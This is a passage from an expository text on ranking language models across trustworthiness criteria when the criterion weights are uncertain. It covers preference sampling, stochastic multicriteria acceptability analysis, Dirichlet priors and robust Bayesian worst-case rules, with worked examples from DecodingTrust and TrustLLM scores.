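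In *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, Horton and Ross consider people who are unsure which theory of value is right and think the right one may leave some rankings open. They argue that the dominant views cannot handle this combination of uncertainty and possible open rankings. On their own view, an option is permissible if it has the highest expected utility under some permissible set of preferences.

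Suppose an evaluator is 50% confident that equal weights are right and 50% confident in a theory that permits the robustness focus, the toxicity focus and anything between them. If Horton and Ross's view is applied to weights, the evaluator would take each set of weights the theory permits and average it with the equal weights. Llama-2 then comes first every time, though at the robustness end it beats GPT-3.5 by only 72.2 to 72.1.

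### When a probability distribution makes sense

If a right weighting exists and the evaluator does not know it, a probability distribution is a natural way to express the uncertainty. It says how likely each weighting is to be right, and new evidence can change it. The expected score is also easy to calculate, because it equals the score at the average weights:

E[S(m, w)] = S(m, E[w]),

where E stands for the average over the distribution.

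When values conflict, this same equation leads to an objection. An evaluator who starts with thousands of permissible weightings and maximises the expected score ends up using only their average. Levi makes this argument about probabilities, following the statistician Leonard Savage. If someone gives one view a probability of x and another 1 − x, the two combine into a third view, and the person is now committed to that view rather than undecided. Levi adds that value judgments of this kind are neither true nor false, so they cannot have a probability of being true.

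The uniform distribution treats all weightings as equally likely. Its average is equal weights, so an evaluator who uses it to maximise the expected score chooses Llama-2 because of the same fragile 2.3-point lead. The evaluator also takes a definite position on privacy, because with eight criteria the distribution implies a 92% probability that privacy deserves less than 30% of the weight.

The objection does not apply to every use of a distribution. An evaluator may draw random weights only to explore the weight set and see how often each model wins. When people disagree, a distribution can also record what share of them holds each view, though not who is right. And anyone who believes that moral questions have correct answers can regard an apparent value conflict as ignorance of those answers. Whether a distribution is appropriate therefore depends partly on whether such answers exist,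 which is unsettled.

### How precise expert judgments are

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues is indirect evidence of how much precision to expect from experts. It had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

Suppose an evaluator took the five risks with the highest mean severity and weighted each by dividing the experts' figure for it by the total for all five. Mean severity ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5, so each risk would get about 20%. If the evaluator used the chance of catastrophe instead, false information, with a chance of only 12.8%, would get a weight of 14%, and dangerous capabilities would get 24%. Neither method is clearly right. Using the mean treats every step on the scale as equal, although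 level three covers up to 99 deaths and level five more than a million, while using the chance of catastrophe leaves out all lesser harm.

The experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were, especially for risks with no historical record. Saeri and colleagues give no figure for how much the three rounds narrowed the severity estimates, and they set no threshold for consensus on them. They say the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements. An evaluator should not count on further rounds of discussion to produce exact weights.

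The comparison between risks is also weak because experts rated severity only in their own fields, so each risk had a different panel of between 34 and 163 people. When all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, no risk was chosen by more than 27% of them. Overreliance on AI came eighth in this ranking but twentieth by severity. When a panel sets weights, the same people should therefore compare all the criteria.

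*Pairwise comparison* derives weights from judgments of how many times more important one criterion is than another. *Trustworthiness evaluation of Large language models using multi-criteria decision making* (2025) used the hesitant fuzzy analytic hierarchy process (AHP), a version in which experts can give several possible answers when they are unsure. The study compared seven language models on fairness, robustness, integrity, explainability and safety. GPT-4o came first, and the open-source models scored lower, especially on safety and explainability.

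The calculation included the experts' hesitation but produced a single ranking. To find out whether GPT-4o's lead depended on how the method resolved that hesitation, an evaluator would have to keep the ranges and rank the models across them. Inconsistent answers can also supply ranges. Someone who says that privacy matters twice as much as toxicity, and toxicity three times as much as fairness, should say that privacy matters six times as much as fairness. If the same person says four times when asked directly, a range from four to six is a fairer record of their view than either number.

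### Trade-offs that nobody stated

Weights can also be implicit in decisions. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, studied emergency triage, where a model must decide whether to send a patient to the emergency department. It can miss an emergency or refer someone unnecessarily. If missing an emergency is R times as bad, the model should refer the patient whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds

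1 / (1 + R).

For R = 10, the threshold is about 9%. For R = 1/10, it is about 91%.

The researchers tested six models at three levels of reasoning on 1,248 versions of medical cases written by clinicians. They asked each model for the probability of an emergency and, in a separate query, for a recommendation, then calculated which R best explained the recommendations. With no instructions about priorities, all the models treated missed emergencies as worse, but how much worse varied widely with the model and the level of reasoning. If a hospital does not state R, the model's recommendations will therefore reflect a value judgment that the hospital did not make and cannot easily predict.

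This may help to explain the poor results of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that caught only 48% of clear emergencies in an earlier test. Yamin and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini, the model reportedly behind it, was good at ranking patients by risk. When they told the model that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, it caught roughly half again as many emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals. They could not test the service itself, and the trade-off does not explain all of its errors. Given such instructions, the Claude models adjusted their decisions in the right direction but less than requested, and the smallest models hardly changed theirs when reasoning was switched off.

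A low benchmark score may therefore reflect a default trade-off that a better prompt would correct. The evaluator should test the model with the hospital's own priorities in the prompt before rejecting it. Yamin and colleagues point out that a crowded city hospital and a remote clinic may reasonably differ, so no single R would suit everyone.

The formula also helps when people find it hard to state a ratio. A clinician might say that a 5% chance of an emergency is too low to justify a referral and a 20% chance is clearly enough, without being sure where the line falls. That puts R between 4 and 19.

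### From statements to inequalities

Each such statement becomes one or more inequalities. These are added to the usual requirements that weights are never negative and sum to 1. In the table, w(privacy) is the weight of privacy on the raw 0 to 100 scale. The last column shows which of Steinle's three weight vectors each statement excludes.

| Kind of statement | Example | Inequality | Excludes |
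|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Privacy matters at least as much as toxicity, and toxicity at least as much as fairness | w(privacy) ≥ w(toxicity) ≥ w(fairness) | Toxicity focus |
| Interval | Privacy deserves 10% to 25% of the weight | 0.10 ≤ w(privacy) ≤ 0.25 | Robustness focus |
| Ratio bound | Privacy matters one to three times as much as toxicity | w(toxicity) ≤ w(privacy) ≤ 3 × w(toxicity) | Toxicity focus |
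| Cap | No criterion deserves more than 30% | every weight ≤ 0.30 | None |
| Mixture around a central guess | Equal weights are about right, but 20% of the weight could go anywhere | every weight ≥ 0.10 | Robustness focus |

The mixture needs some explanation. If c is the central guess, v is any weight vector and ε is the share of the weight left open, the set contains every

w = (1 − ε)c + εv.

Each criterion then keeps at least 1 − ε of its central weight. With equal weights and ε = 0.20, the minimum is 80% of 12.5%, or 10%.

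All these inequalities are linear, so any combination of them gives a convex set with flat sides and a finite number of corners. Weighted scores are linear too, so a model that beats a rival at every corner beats it throughout the set.

Stating that privacy matters at least as much as toxicity rules out half of the possible weightings, including the toxicity focus, but any of the three models could still win. Llama-2 wins under equal weights, GPT-4 under the robustness focus, and GPT-3.5 when machine ethics has all the weight. The statement does little to narrow the choice because Llama-2 is far ahead of both rivals on privacy and toxicity, so shifting weight between those two criteria hardly affects the result. A statement about machine ethics, where Llama-2 is far behind, would help more.

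Adding the mixture from the table gives every criterion at least 10% of the weight, which leaves 20% to distribute. GPT-4 can no longer win, because it overtakes GPT-3.5 only if more than 80% of the spare weight goes to out-of-distribution robustness, and in that case Llama-2 is still at least 1.7 points ahead of GPT-4. Llama-2 wins in much of the remaining set of weights, but GPT-3.5 wins by 75.3 to 67.9 if all the spare weight goes to machine ethics.

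When statements come from different people, imposing all of them keeps only the weightings that everyone accepts, and there may be none. If the privacy officer says that privacy matters more than toxicity and the psychiatrist says the opposite, no weighting satisfies both. Levi's approach would keep every weighting that either of them accepts, along with all the averages between them.

### Too wide and too narrow

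A weight set is too wide if it contains weightings that the evaluator would immediately reject. The whole simplex, for example, includes a weighting that gives fairness all the weight. The 30% cap removes such extremes but still allows Llama-2, GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 to win. GPT-3.5 wins, for example, if privacy, toxicity, adversarial robustness, adversarial demonstrations and machine ethics get 20% each. An evaluator who cannot narrow the set further should leave it wide and accept that the weights alone will not determine which system to choose.

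A set of weightings is too narrow if it excludes any that the evaluator has no reason to reject. Llama-2 wins throughout a mixture around equal weights only if the open share ε is below about 4.7%. If intervals define the set instead, Llama-2 wins throughout only if every weight is within 1.3 percentage points of 12.5%. The evidence on expert judgment does not support such precision. In the Delphi figures, switching from mean severity to the chance of catastrophe moves the weight of false information by more than five percentage points.

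Evaluators can check a boundary by proposing a weighting just outside it and asking what is wrong with that weighting. If nobody can say, the boundary should move outwards. This is best done before anyone has seen which model wins. Otherwise, an evaluator who prefers Llama-2 and knows that it loses its lead when machine ethics gets about 17% of the weight will be tempted to find reasons for a cap of 15%.

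## Sampling many weightings and counting wins

An evaluator who cannot settle on one weight vector can still estimate how much of the weight set favours each model. The simplest way is to draw thousands of weight vectors at random and count how often each model wins. Steinle calls this *preference sampling* and compares each weight vector to a member of a hiring panel who recommends a candidate according to their own priorities. The candidate with the most recommendations gets the job.

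### The procedure

1. Choose a probability distribution over weight vectors, usually a Dirichlet distribution.
2. Draw one weight vector from it.
3. Compute every model's weighted score under those weights.
4. Record which model has the highest score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then divide each model's wins by the number of draws.

The result is each model's *acceptability*, the share of sampled weight vectors under which it comes first.

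Suppose one draw gives machine ethics 25% of the weight, fairness 21.25%, out-of-distribution robustness 18.75%, stereotype bias 12.5%, adversarial demonstrations 10%, toxicity 6.25%, privacy 3.75% and adversarial robustness 2.5%. GPT-3.5 then scores 77.9, Llama-2 73.3 and GPT-4 73.2, so GPT-3.5 gets one win and the others get none.

Acceptability found this way is an estimate. If a model's true share is a and there are N draws, the standard error is

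√(a(1 − a) / N).

For a share near 56%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 draws and half a point with 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many draws. A model that never wins in N draws probably has a true share below about 3/N. More draws don't correct errors in the scores or a badly chosen distribution of weightings.

The evaluator can sample weight vectors from the whole simplex or only from those that agree with stated preferences. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* allows both. The easiest way to restrict the sample is to discard draws that break a stated inequality. With eight criteria, about 39% of uniform draws satisfy the 30% cap, so discarding the rest takes little extra computation.

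### The Dirichlet distribution

A Dirichlet distribution has one positive parameter α for each criterion. If α₀ is the sum of these parameters, the weight of criterion i has

mean = αᵢ / α₀

variance = mean × (1 − mean) / (α₀ + 1).

The ratios between the parameters determine the average weights, and the sum of the parameters determines how tightly the draws cluster around those averages. When all eight parameters are 1, every weight vector is equally likely, and each weight averages 12.5% with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. When all eight are 10, the average is the same but the standard deviation falls to 3.7 points. When all eight are 0.1, it rises to about 25 points, and many draws put most of the weight on a single criterion.

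The Dirichlet distribution lets an evaluator move gradually between exact weights and no stated weights. *A simple way to unify multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA)* (Saint-Hilary, Cadour and colleagues, 2017) proposed using it to judge the benefits and risks of medicines. An evaluator can start with a best guess mᵢ at each weight and a number c that expresses confidence in the guesses, then set the distribution's parameters to αᵢ = c × mᵢ. As c grows, the sampled weights get closer to the best guesses and the procedure approaches an ordinary weighted score. With eight criteria, equal guesses and c = 8, the distribution is uniform over all possible weightings. *Quantitative decision-making in drug development* (Saint-Hilary, 2018) applied the method to a placebo-controlled trial of two antidepressants.

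### Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis

The idea is much older than language models. *SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) introduced stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis for groups of decision makers who need not state any preferences. The analyst starts with an option and finds the weights that would make it best, which reverses the usual process of choosing weights first.

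Lahdelma and Salminen (2001), in *SMAA-2*, extended the method. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) names three central measures in this version:

- The *rank acceptability index* is the share of weight vectors that put an option in a given rank. Under any one weight vector, an option's rank is one plus the number of options that score higher.
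- The *central weight vector* is the average of all the weight vectors under which an option comes first. It describes the typical priorities of someone who would choose that option.
- The *confidence factor* is the probability that an option comes first when the weights equal its central weight vector.

The confidence factor is useful only if the scores are uncertain. If the scores are exact and combined in a weighted sum, the average of all the weightings under which a system wins is also a weighting under which it wins, so its confidence factor is always 100%. An evaluator using DecodingTrust would have to include the sampling error of each score for the factor to be informative.

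For uniform weights and a few models, the shares can also be worked out exactly. Let dᵢ be one model's lead over another on criterion i, negative where it is behind. If all the leads differ, the first model wins under a share of weightings equal to the sum, over every criterion i on which it leads, of

∏ dᵢ / (dᵢ − dⱼ),

where the product runs over all the other criteria j. For Llama-2 against GPT-3.5, this comes to 62.7%. A longer calculation of the same kind gives the rank acceptabilities for all three models in the running example.

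| Model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 60.9% | 12.6% | 26.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.6% | 60.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4 | 7.6% | 27.4% | 65.0% |

Llama-2 comes first about twice as often as GPT-3.5, but it also comes last three times as often, which an evaluator who looked only at the first column would miss.

### Steinle's experiments

Steinle tried preference sampling on DecodingTrust and on TrustLLM, a benchmark that scores 21 models on truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. With every α set to 1, GPT-4 won about 45% of the draws on TrustLLM. The 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 won 18.9%, a small Llama-3 13.2%, Mixtral 13.1% and Open Assistant 9.8%. The other 16 models got 0.0%. Steinle considers this an advantage over averaging because the user has far fewer models to compare.

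On DecodingTrust, the smallest Llama-2 won 56.3% of the draws, about four points less than the published scores imply. The five models missing from the table above barely affect this comparison, because together they lead under fewer than 0.5% of weightings. The paper lists the same six parameters beside every DecodingTrust result in this experiment, although the benchmark has eight criteria, so it is unclear which settings produced the 56.3%.

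Steinle then raised the parameters of selected criteria to represent users with particular priorities. The table gives the leading model on each benchmark and its share of the draws.

| Emphasis | TrustLLM | DecodingTrust |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | GPT-4, 94.0% | GPT-4, 81.2% |
| Privacy | Llama-2, 87.7% | Llama-2, 91.5% |
| Fairness | Open Assistant, 74.0% | Llama-2, 94.1% |
| Robustness and privacy | GPT-4, 59.8% | Llama-2, 50.7% |
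| Robustness and fairness | GPT-4, 65.6% | Llama-2, 66.7% |
| Privacy and fairness | Llama-2, 81.1% | Llama-2, 99.3% |
| All three | Llama-2, 52.7% | Llama-2, 89.9% |

Both benchmarks favour GPT-4 for robustness and Llama-2 for privacy. They disagree about fairness, which Steinle attributes to DecodingTrust not having tested Open Assistant. They also disagree when the user cares about both robustness and privacy, so for that user the choice of benchmark matters as much as the weights. Neither benchmark's winner has a large majority in that case.

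In another experiment, meant to show the effect of confidence, Steinle raised the parameter of one criterion on which Llama-2 does best (privacy, for TrustLLM) and left the others at 1.

| Parameter of the favoured criterion | Average weight of privacy in TrustLLM | Leader on TrustLLM | Llama-2 on DecodingTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | GPT-4, 44.8% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 29% | Llama-2, 44.0% | 68.6% |
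| 3 | 38% | Llama-2, 64.4% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 44% | Llama-2, 79.6% | 85.9% |
| 5 | 50% | Llama-2, 87.4% | 91.4% |
| 10 | 67% | Llama-2, 99.3% | 99.4% |

The second column, which follows from the formula for the mean, suggests a different reading. Between the first row and the last, the average weight of privacy quadruples, while its standard deviation falls only from 14 percentage points to 12. The experiment therefore mostly shows the effect of caring more about privacy, and very little about the effect of becoming surer of an existing view. Multiplying all the parameters by the same number would test confidence alone, because it keeps the average weights fixed.

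### Random weights as a check on published rankings

In 2026, several groups used random weights to test whether their existing rankings would hold under other priorities. Deniz and colleagues did this with their 10,000 random weightings of the aiXamine scores, setting every α to 1. Other groups got very different results, depending on how the models' scores compared and how widely the weights varied.

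Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked 4,576 models by their average on six capability tests. In 10,000 uniform draws of the weights, the leader under equal weights lost first place 38% of the time, and 23 different models reached the top. That share rose to 63% at α = 0.1 and fell to 19% at α = 5 and 12% at α = 10. Sha and Zhao conclude that the top place is a matter of weighting convention. Someone who thinks equal weights are roughly right could reply that the leader keeps its place in 88% of draws at α = 10. A claim that a ranking is robust or fragile therefore means little without the α used.

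Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, used the same check on four small language models that judge whether an AI agent's actions were safe under a written policy. They measured how often a judge changed its verdict when they reworded the policy without changing its meaning, whether loosening the policy moved verdicts in the right direction, and how many of the changed verdicts concerned clear-cut cases. They combined the three measures using 2,000 random sets of weights, and GPT-5.4-mini came first with essentially every set.

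In Weng and colleagues' table, GPT-5.4-mini trails the other three judges on one of the three measures, although they write that it had the best result on all three. When they loosened the policy, 99.2% of its changed verdicts went in the right direction, compared with 100% for the others. On the published figures, Claude Haiku 4.5 would overtake it under about 1.4% of weightings sampled uniformly, so first place is very robust but not guaranteed. Last place was less secure. It went to Gemini 3 Flash or DeepSeek-V3.2 depending on how the researchers treated answers that their software could not read. Sampling more weightings cannot resolve this, because the uncertainty is in the scores, not the weights.

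Such a check can also use weights chosen by hand instead of random draws. Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026), in *BankerToolBench*, ranked nine models on investment-banking tasks under nine alternative sets of weights, including one that tripled the importance of technical correctness. GPT-5.4 stayed first every time, and no model moved more than one place. A few hand-picked sets are easier to explain to a client than a distribution, but they can miss a combination of weights that would change the result.

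### Wins ignore margins

A win by a tenth of a point counts as much as a win by forty points, and second place counts for nothing. A small example shows how badly this can go. Three models have scores on two criteria:

- A scores 100 and 0.
- B scores 0 and 100.
- C scores 55 and 55.

If w is the weight of the first criterion, A scores 100w, B scores 100(1 − w) and C always scores 55. A wins when w is above 0.55, B wins when it is below 0.45, and C wins in between. Under uniform weights, A and B each have an acceptability of 45% and C has 10%. But C has the highest average score, at 55 compared with 50 for each of the others. It comes second in the other 90% of weightings, so it is never last, while A and B are each last half the time. An evaluator who chose by acceptability would therefore reject C, even though it is the only model without a disastrous weakness.

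Steinle's TrustLLM results show a similar pattern for Ernie, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. It ranked second of the 21 models by average score, with 75.1 against GPT-4's 80.6, but got 0.0% in preference sampling. Open Assistant, which ranked seventeenth by average score with 40.9, got 9.8%.

Part of the reason is that Steinle counted wins twice. Each TrustLLM criterion combines several narrower measures, so Steinle first sampled weights for those measures and used each model's share of wins as its score on the criterion. Ernie averaged 72.7 on robustness but never won there, so its robustness score became 0, while GPT-4's went from 98.9 to 99.7. This step removed most of the credit for being consistently good before the second round of sampling began. On the original averages, Ernie would come first if safety and privacy each had half of the weight, scoring 72.7 against 71.2 for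 the runner-up, the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2. It would also beat GPT-4 in a direct comparison under about 28% of weightings drawn uniformly at random.

Steinle acknowledges that the method ignores the gap between first and second place and may penalise models that often finish second, and leaves a better scoring rule to future work. SMAA already includes one remedy. As *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* notes, analysts can order the options by expected rank instead of by wins. In the small example, C comes first with an expected rank of 1.90, while A and B each have 2.05. Ranks still don't show the size of each gap, so it helps to record the weighted scores from every draw as well as the winner. The spread of these scores adds information, although their average is just the score at the average weights.

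### Uniform weights are not neutral

Anyone who runs the procedure must choose a distribution of weights, and most people choose the uniform one to avoid favouring any criterion. A uniform distribution still carries a good deal of information, and what it is depends on the number of criteria. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024), which applied SMAA to country rankings, nevertheless describes uniform weights as suitable for a complete lack of information.

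Under a uniform distribution over n criteria, the chance that a given weight exceeds one half is (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹. Two weights cannot both exceed one half, so the chance that any of them does is n times that:

- 75% with three criteria
- 6.25% with eight criteria.

Someone who samples weightings uniformly over the eight DecodingTrust criteria is almost 94% sure that no single failure matters more than all the others together. A hospital that considers a privacy leak worse than everything else combined will find its view in fewer than 1% of the draws. With a table of three criteria, it would find that view in 25% of them. The hospital knows no more in one case than in the other, so at most one of these distributions can express its ignorance.

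Splitting one criterion into several has a related effect, because each part gets its own parameter. With uniform weights on all eight DecodingTrust criteria, the three robustness criteria together get more than half the weight in 22.7% of draws. If the evaluator averages those three into one criterion and samples uniformly over the resulting six, robustness gets more than half the weight in 3.1% of draws, and the shares of wins change accordingly.

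| Uniform weights over | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight criteria | 31.6% | 7.6% | 60.9% |
| Six criteria, with robustness averaged | 24.2% | 0.9% | 74.9% |

GPT-4 goes from winning occasionally to almost never winning, though nobody has changed a score or expressed a preference. Giving each of the three robustness criteria an α of one third fixes this, because robustness as a whole then has the same parameter as any other concern.

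Larger collections of tests have the same problem. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) took eight benchmarks in turn and listed each four extra times. Under equal weights, this moved models by 5.9 ranks on average and one model by 127. When known copies were given a shared weight throughout the calculation, no model moved. Exact copies are easy to find, but real benchmarks overlap less obviously. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of 0.96 between the leaderboard's reasoning test, BBH, and its knowledge test, MMLU-Pro. When they removed MMLU-Pro, the leading model fell to fourth.

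The share of wins also depends on how the scores are scaled. With weightings drawn uniformly at random, GPT-4 beats Llama-2 under 28.4% of them on the raw DecodingTrust scores, and under 37.6% when each criterion is rescaled to run from the worst to the best of the eight models. The same weights imply different trade-offs on the two scales, so a distribution that is uniform on one is not uniform on the other.

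This limits what the shares can mean. Steinle suggests reading them as the probability that each model is the most trustworthy, within the region of weights that the α values describe. But if an evaluator chose the uniform distribution only for lack of a better one, that probability doesn't reflect any beliefs about the weights, and Llama-2's 60.9% is only the fraction of the space of weightings in which it wins.

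### Similar models split the wins

Counting first places is a form of plurality voting, in which similar candidates take votes from each other. Steinle suspected that GPT-3.5 was taking wins from GPT-4 in this way on DecodingTrust, and the exact shares support this. When only GPT-4 and Llama-2 are compared, GPT-4 wins for 28.4% of uniform weightings. Adding GPT-3.5 cuts GPT-4's share to 7.6%, while Llama-2's falls only from 71.6% to 60.9%. Most weightings that favor GPT-4 also favor GPT-3.5, which usually scores slightly higher.

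Adding a near-copy of a system to the comparison can change which system wins. Suppose Meta had submitted two versions of Llama-2, one a hundredth of a point better on toxicity and the other a hundredth of a point better on privacy. The first would win about 31% of weightings and the second about 30%. GPT-3.5 would come first with just under 32%, even though either version alone would have beaten it by almost two to one. Developers often release several variants of a model at once, so this could easily happen on a real shortlist.

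To keep similar variants from splitting wins, the evaluator can include only one variant from each family, or add up each family's wins before choosing within it. The evaluator can also use the pairwise winning index, which *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* describes as part of the SMAA toolkit. It is the share of weightings under which one option beats another, so adding a third option cannot affect it. Llama-2 beats GPT-3.5 under 62.7% of weightings drawn uniformly and beats GPT-4 under 71.6%, however many copies of each are on the list. Like acceptability, though, the index doesn't measure the margin of each win, and it depends on the distribution from which the weightings are drawn.

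### What the shares can tell an evaluator

These objections apply mainly to using the shares as a decision rule. Lahdelma and Salminen, who invented the method, describe a more modest purpose in *Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis (SMAA)* (2010), which is to find the preferences that would make each option the best or give it a certain rank. This use doesn't require claiming that any weights are right or likely. Ten thousand draws for eight models and eight criteria take 640,000 multiplications, which an ordinary laptop does in well under a second, so an evaluator can try many distributions in one meeting.

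If a model wins nearly every draw under several quite different distributions of weights, further argument about the weights is probably not worthwhile. GPT-5.4-mini did this under one distribution. A share of zero is harder to interpret, because it may mean that no weighting favours the model, or that the model, like Ernie, wins only when the lower-level scores are combined differently.

When results fall in between, the most useful output is often the average weights under which each model wins. Across the uniformly sampled weightings where GPT-3.5 beats Llama-2, machine ethics gets 20.7% of the weight on average and adversarial demonstrations get 17.7%. Where Llama-2 wins, those averages are 7.6% and 9.4%, and toxicity and privacy get about 15% each. A panel that cannot state eight exact weights may still be able to say which set of averages is closer to its priorities, but if its members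 cannot agree on that, sampling more weightings will not help them.

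## Robust Bayesian analysis: does the choice survive a change of prior?

An evaluator who counts wins ignores the margins between models. To include them, the evaluator can take the ordinary Bayesian approach of putting a prior (a probability distribution) on the weights, calculating each model's expected score and choosing the model with the highest score.

### Only the average weights matter

As noted earlier, a model's expected weighted score equals its score at the average weights. The reason is that the scores x are fixed numbers and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations:

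E[S(m, w)] = E[w₁]x₁(m) + … + E[w₈]x₈(m) = S(m, E[w]).

Changing the spread of a symmetric Dirichlet prior over the DecodingTrust criteria does not change Llama-2's expected lead over GPT-3.5. Every such prior gives the criteria equal weights on average, so the lead is 2.3 points whether α is 0.1 or 10.

Sampling the weights can give a different result from using their averages when the evaluator counts how often each model wins, or when the score is not linear in the weights, as with a weighted product. Suppose model A scores 0.25 and 1 on two criteria and model B scores 0.52 on both. With half the weight on each criterion, A's product is 0.50 and B's is 0.52, so B is ahead. If the first weight is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, A's expected product is 0.54 and A is ahead. Using average weights can also fail when the scores are uncertain and related to the weights. For instance,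 if more patients than expected type in their medical histories, privacy may deserve more weight and the model may also leak more often.

Averaging over weightings can also give different answers depending on how the weightings are expressed. Boutilier warns that decisions based on "expected expected utility", the average of expected utility over possible utility functions, are sensitive to how those functions are represented. Suppose two views are equally likely to be right. The first gives toxicity 90% of the weight and machine ethics 10%, and the second gives them 20% and 80%. The average is 55% and 45%, and GPT-3.5 beats Llama-2 by 64.7 to 62.3. But the same views could be stated as exchange rates, with toxicity counting 9 times as much as machine ethics on the first view and a quarter as much on the second. The average rate is then 4.6, which gives toxicity 82% of the weight, and Llama-2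 wins by 19 points. Making every weighting sum to 1 therefore affects how much influence each view has on the decision.

### From one prior to a class of priors

Because the choice depends on the average weights, the evaluator needs to know whether a different average would change it. Berger, in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, defines robust Bayesian analysis as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. Rios Insua and Ruggeri (2000) present it as a reply to the traditional complaint that Bayesian conclusions depend on subjective inputs.

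The evaluator replaces the single prior with a class of priors and computes the range of each conclusion over the class. If the same model has the highest expected score under every prior in the class, the disagreement about priors does not affect the choice. If not, the evaluator can ask further questions to narrow the class, or accept that the available judgments are not enough to choose a model.

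Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, distinguishes two ways to interpret a class of priors. In a sensitivity analysis, each prior should be one that a sensible person could hold. In the other interpretation, only the class as a whole has to be reasonable, and the individual priors are unimportant. The first interpretation suits an evaluator who must defend a purchase, because a critic can point to any weighting of harms that changed the result and ask who believes it.

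For weighted sums, a class of priors affects the ranges only through its set of average weights. This simplifies the computation and can also reveal that a class is much wider than it seems. Suppose an evaluator says only that there is a 30% to 50% chance that privacy deserves more than 20% of the weight. The average weight of privacy could then be anywhere from about 6% to 60%. At the low end, privacy has a 30% chance of deserving just over 20% and otherwise deserves nothing. At the high end, it has a 50% chance of deserving all the weight and otherwise deserves 20%. Pericchi likewise objects that such statements are natural to elicit, but the classes they define allow very wild priors.

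### Contaminating equal weights

A popular alternative is the *ε-contamination class*. It contains every prior

π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq,

where π₀ is the evaluator's base prior and q is any distribution from a permitted set. Sivaganesan and Berger interpret ε as the amount of uncertainty in the base prior. If q can be anything, the average weights form the mixture around a central guess described earlier, with a share ε of the weight left open.

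With equal weights as the base, Llama-2 leads GPT-3.5 by 2.26 points on average and trails it by 45.8 on machine ethics, its worst criterion in that comparison. Llama-2 therefore stays ahead throughout the class as long as

(1 − ε) × 2.26 − ε × 45.8 ≥ 0,

which gives the limit of 4.7% mentioned earlier. At ε = 0.10, the difference already ranges from 5.3 points in Llama-2's favour to 2.5 against it.

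The *break-even value* is the value at which the leader first changes. It describes only the most damaging direction, so it helps to work out the values for the other directions too. In the table, all the contamination goes to one criterion.

| Criterion that gets the extra weight | ε at which Llama-2 loses first place | Weight of that criterion by then | New leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | 4.7% | 16.6% | GPT-3.5 |
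| Adversarial demonstrations | 8.1% | 19.6% | GPT-3.5 |
| Adversarial robustness | 28.4% | 37.4% | GPT-3.5 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 31.6% | 40.1% | GPT-4 |
| Toxicity, stereotype bias, privacy or fairness | Never | – | – |

A break-even value of 4.7% means that Llama-2 would lose its lead if 4.7% of the weight were moved from the equal weighting to machine ethics. It is not the probability that Llama-2 is the wrong choice. The shift would raise the weight on machine ethics by only about four percentage points, and expert judgments of AI risks are not that precise. Equal weights are therefore too rough a guess to support choosing Llama-2 unless the evaluator has a specific reason to keep the weight on machine ethics low.

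The value also depends on the starting point and the scores. It would be 15.5% if the analysis started from Steinle's toxicity focus. If sampling error had inflated Llama-2's average lead by one point, the value for equal weights would fall to about 2.7%.

### Narrowing the class

The table helps the evaluator choose which questions to ask the panel. Llama-2 is most vulnerable on machine ethics and adversarial demonstrations, so the evaluator might ask whether those two together deserve more weight than toxicity and privacy together. If the panel says no, the most damaging permitted contamination splits the extra weight equally between machine ethics and privacy. Llama-2 trails GPT-3.5 by only 9.25 points on that pair, so the break-even value rises from 4.7% to 19.7%. Asking for this one comparison is more useful than a long general discussion of the weights, provided that the panel answers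 before seeing the scores.

Restricting the shape of the contamination is of limited use here. Sivaganesan and Berger studied contaminations with a single peak, including symmetric ones. But if every permitted q is symmetric around equal weights, its average is also equal weights, so Llama-2 comes first at any ε, and the restriction has excluded the uncertainty that matters. *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors* (Berger and Berliner, 1986) proposes using data to select a good prior from the class in statistical problems, but the evaluator cannot do this without observations of the true weights.

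### The worst-case rule

If the choice still changes within the class, the evaluator needs a rule for choosing anyway. The *worst-case rule*, or Γ-maximin, finds each model's lowest weighted score over the weight set W and picks the model for which this is highest:

choose m to maximise min S(m, w) over all w in W.

Statisticians usually state this rule in terms of losses and call it Γ-minimax. Vidakovic (2000), in *Γ-Minimax*, places it between the older Bayesian and minimax approaches. It is ordinary Bayesian choice when the class contains only one prior, and the classical minimax rule, which guards against the worst possible state, when the class contains every possible prior.

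The rule is easy to apply under the 30% cap. A model's lowest score comes from giving 30% of the weight to each of its three weakest criteria and the remaining 10% to the fourth weakest. For GPT-3.5 those are toxicity, adversarial robustness, privacy and out-of-distribution robustness:

0.30 × (47.0 + 56.7 + 70.1) + 0.10 × 73.6 = 59.5.

GPT-3.5 ranks first because its lowest score is higher than GPT-4's (57.2) and Llama-2's (51.7). Llama-2 does badly because its three weakest criteria, machine ethics, adversarial robustness and adversarial demonstrations, can together have 90% of the weight.

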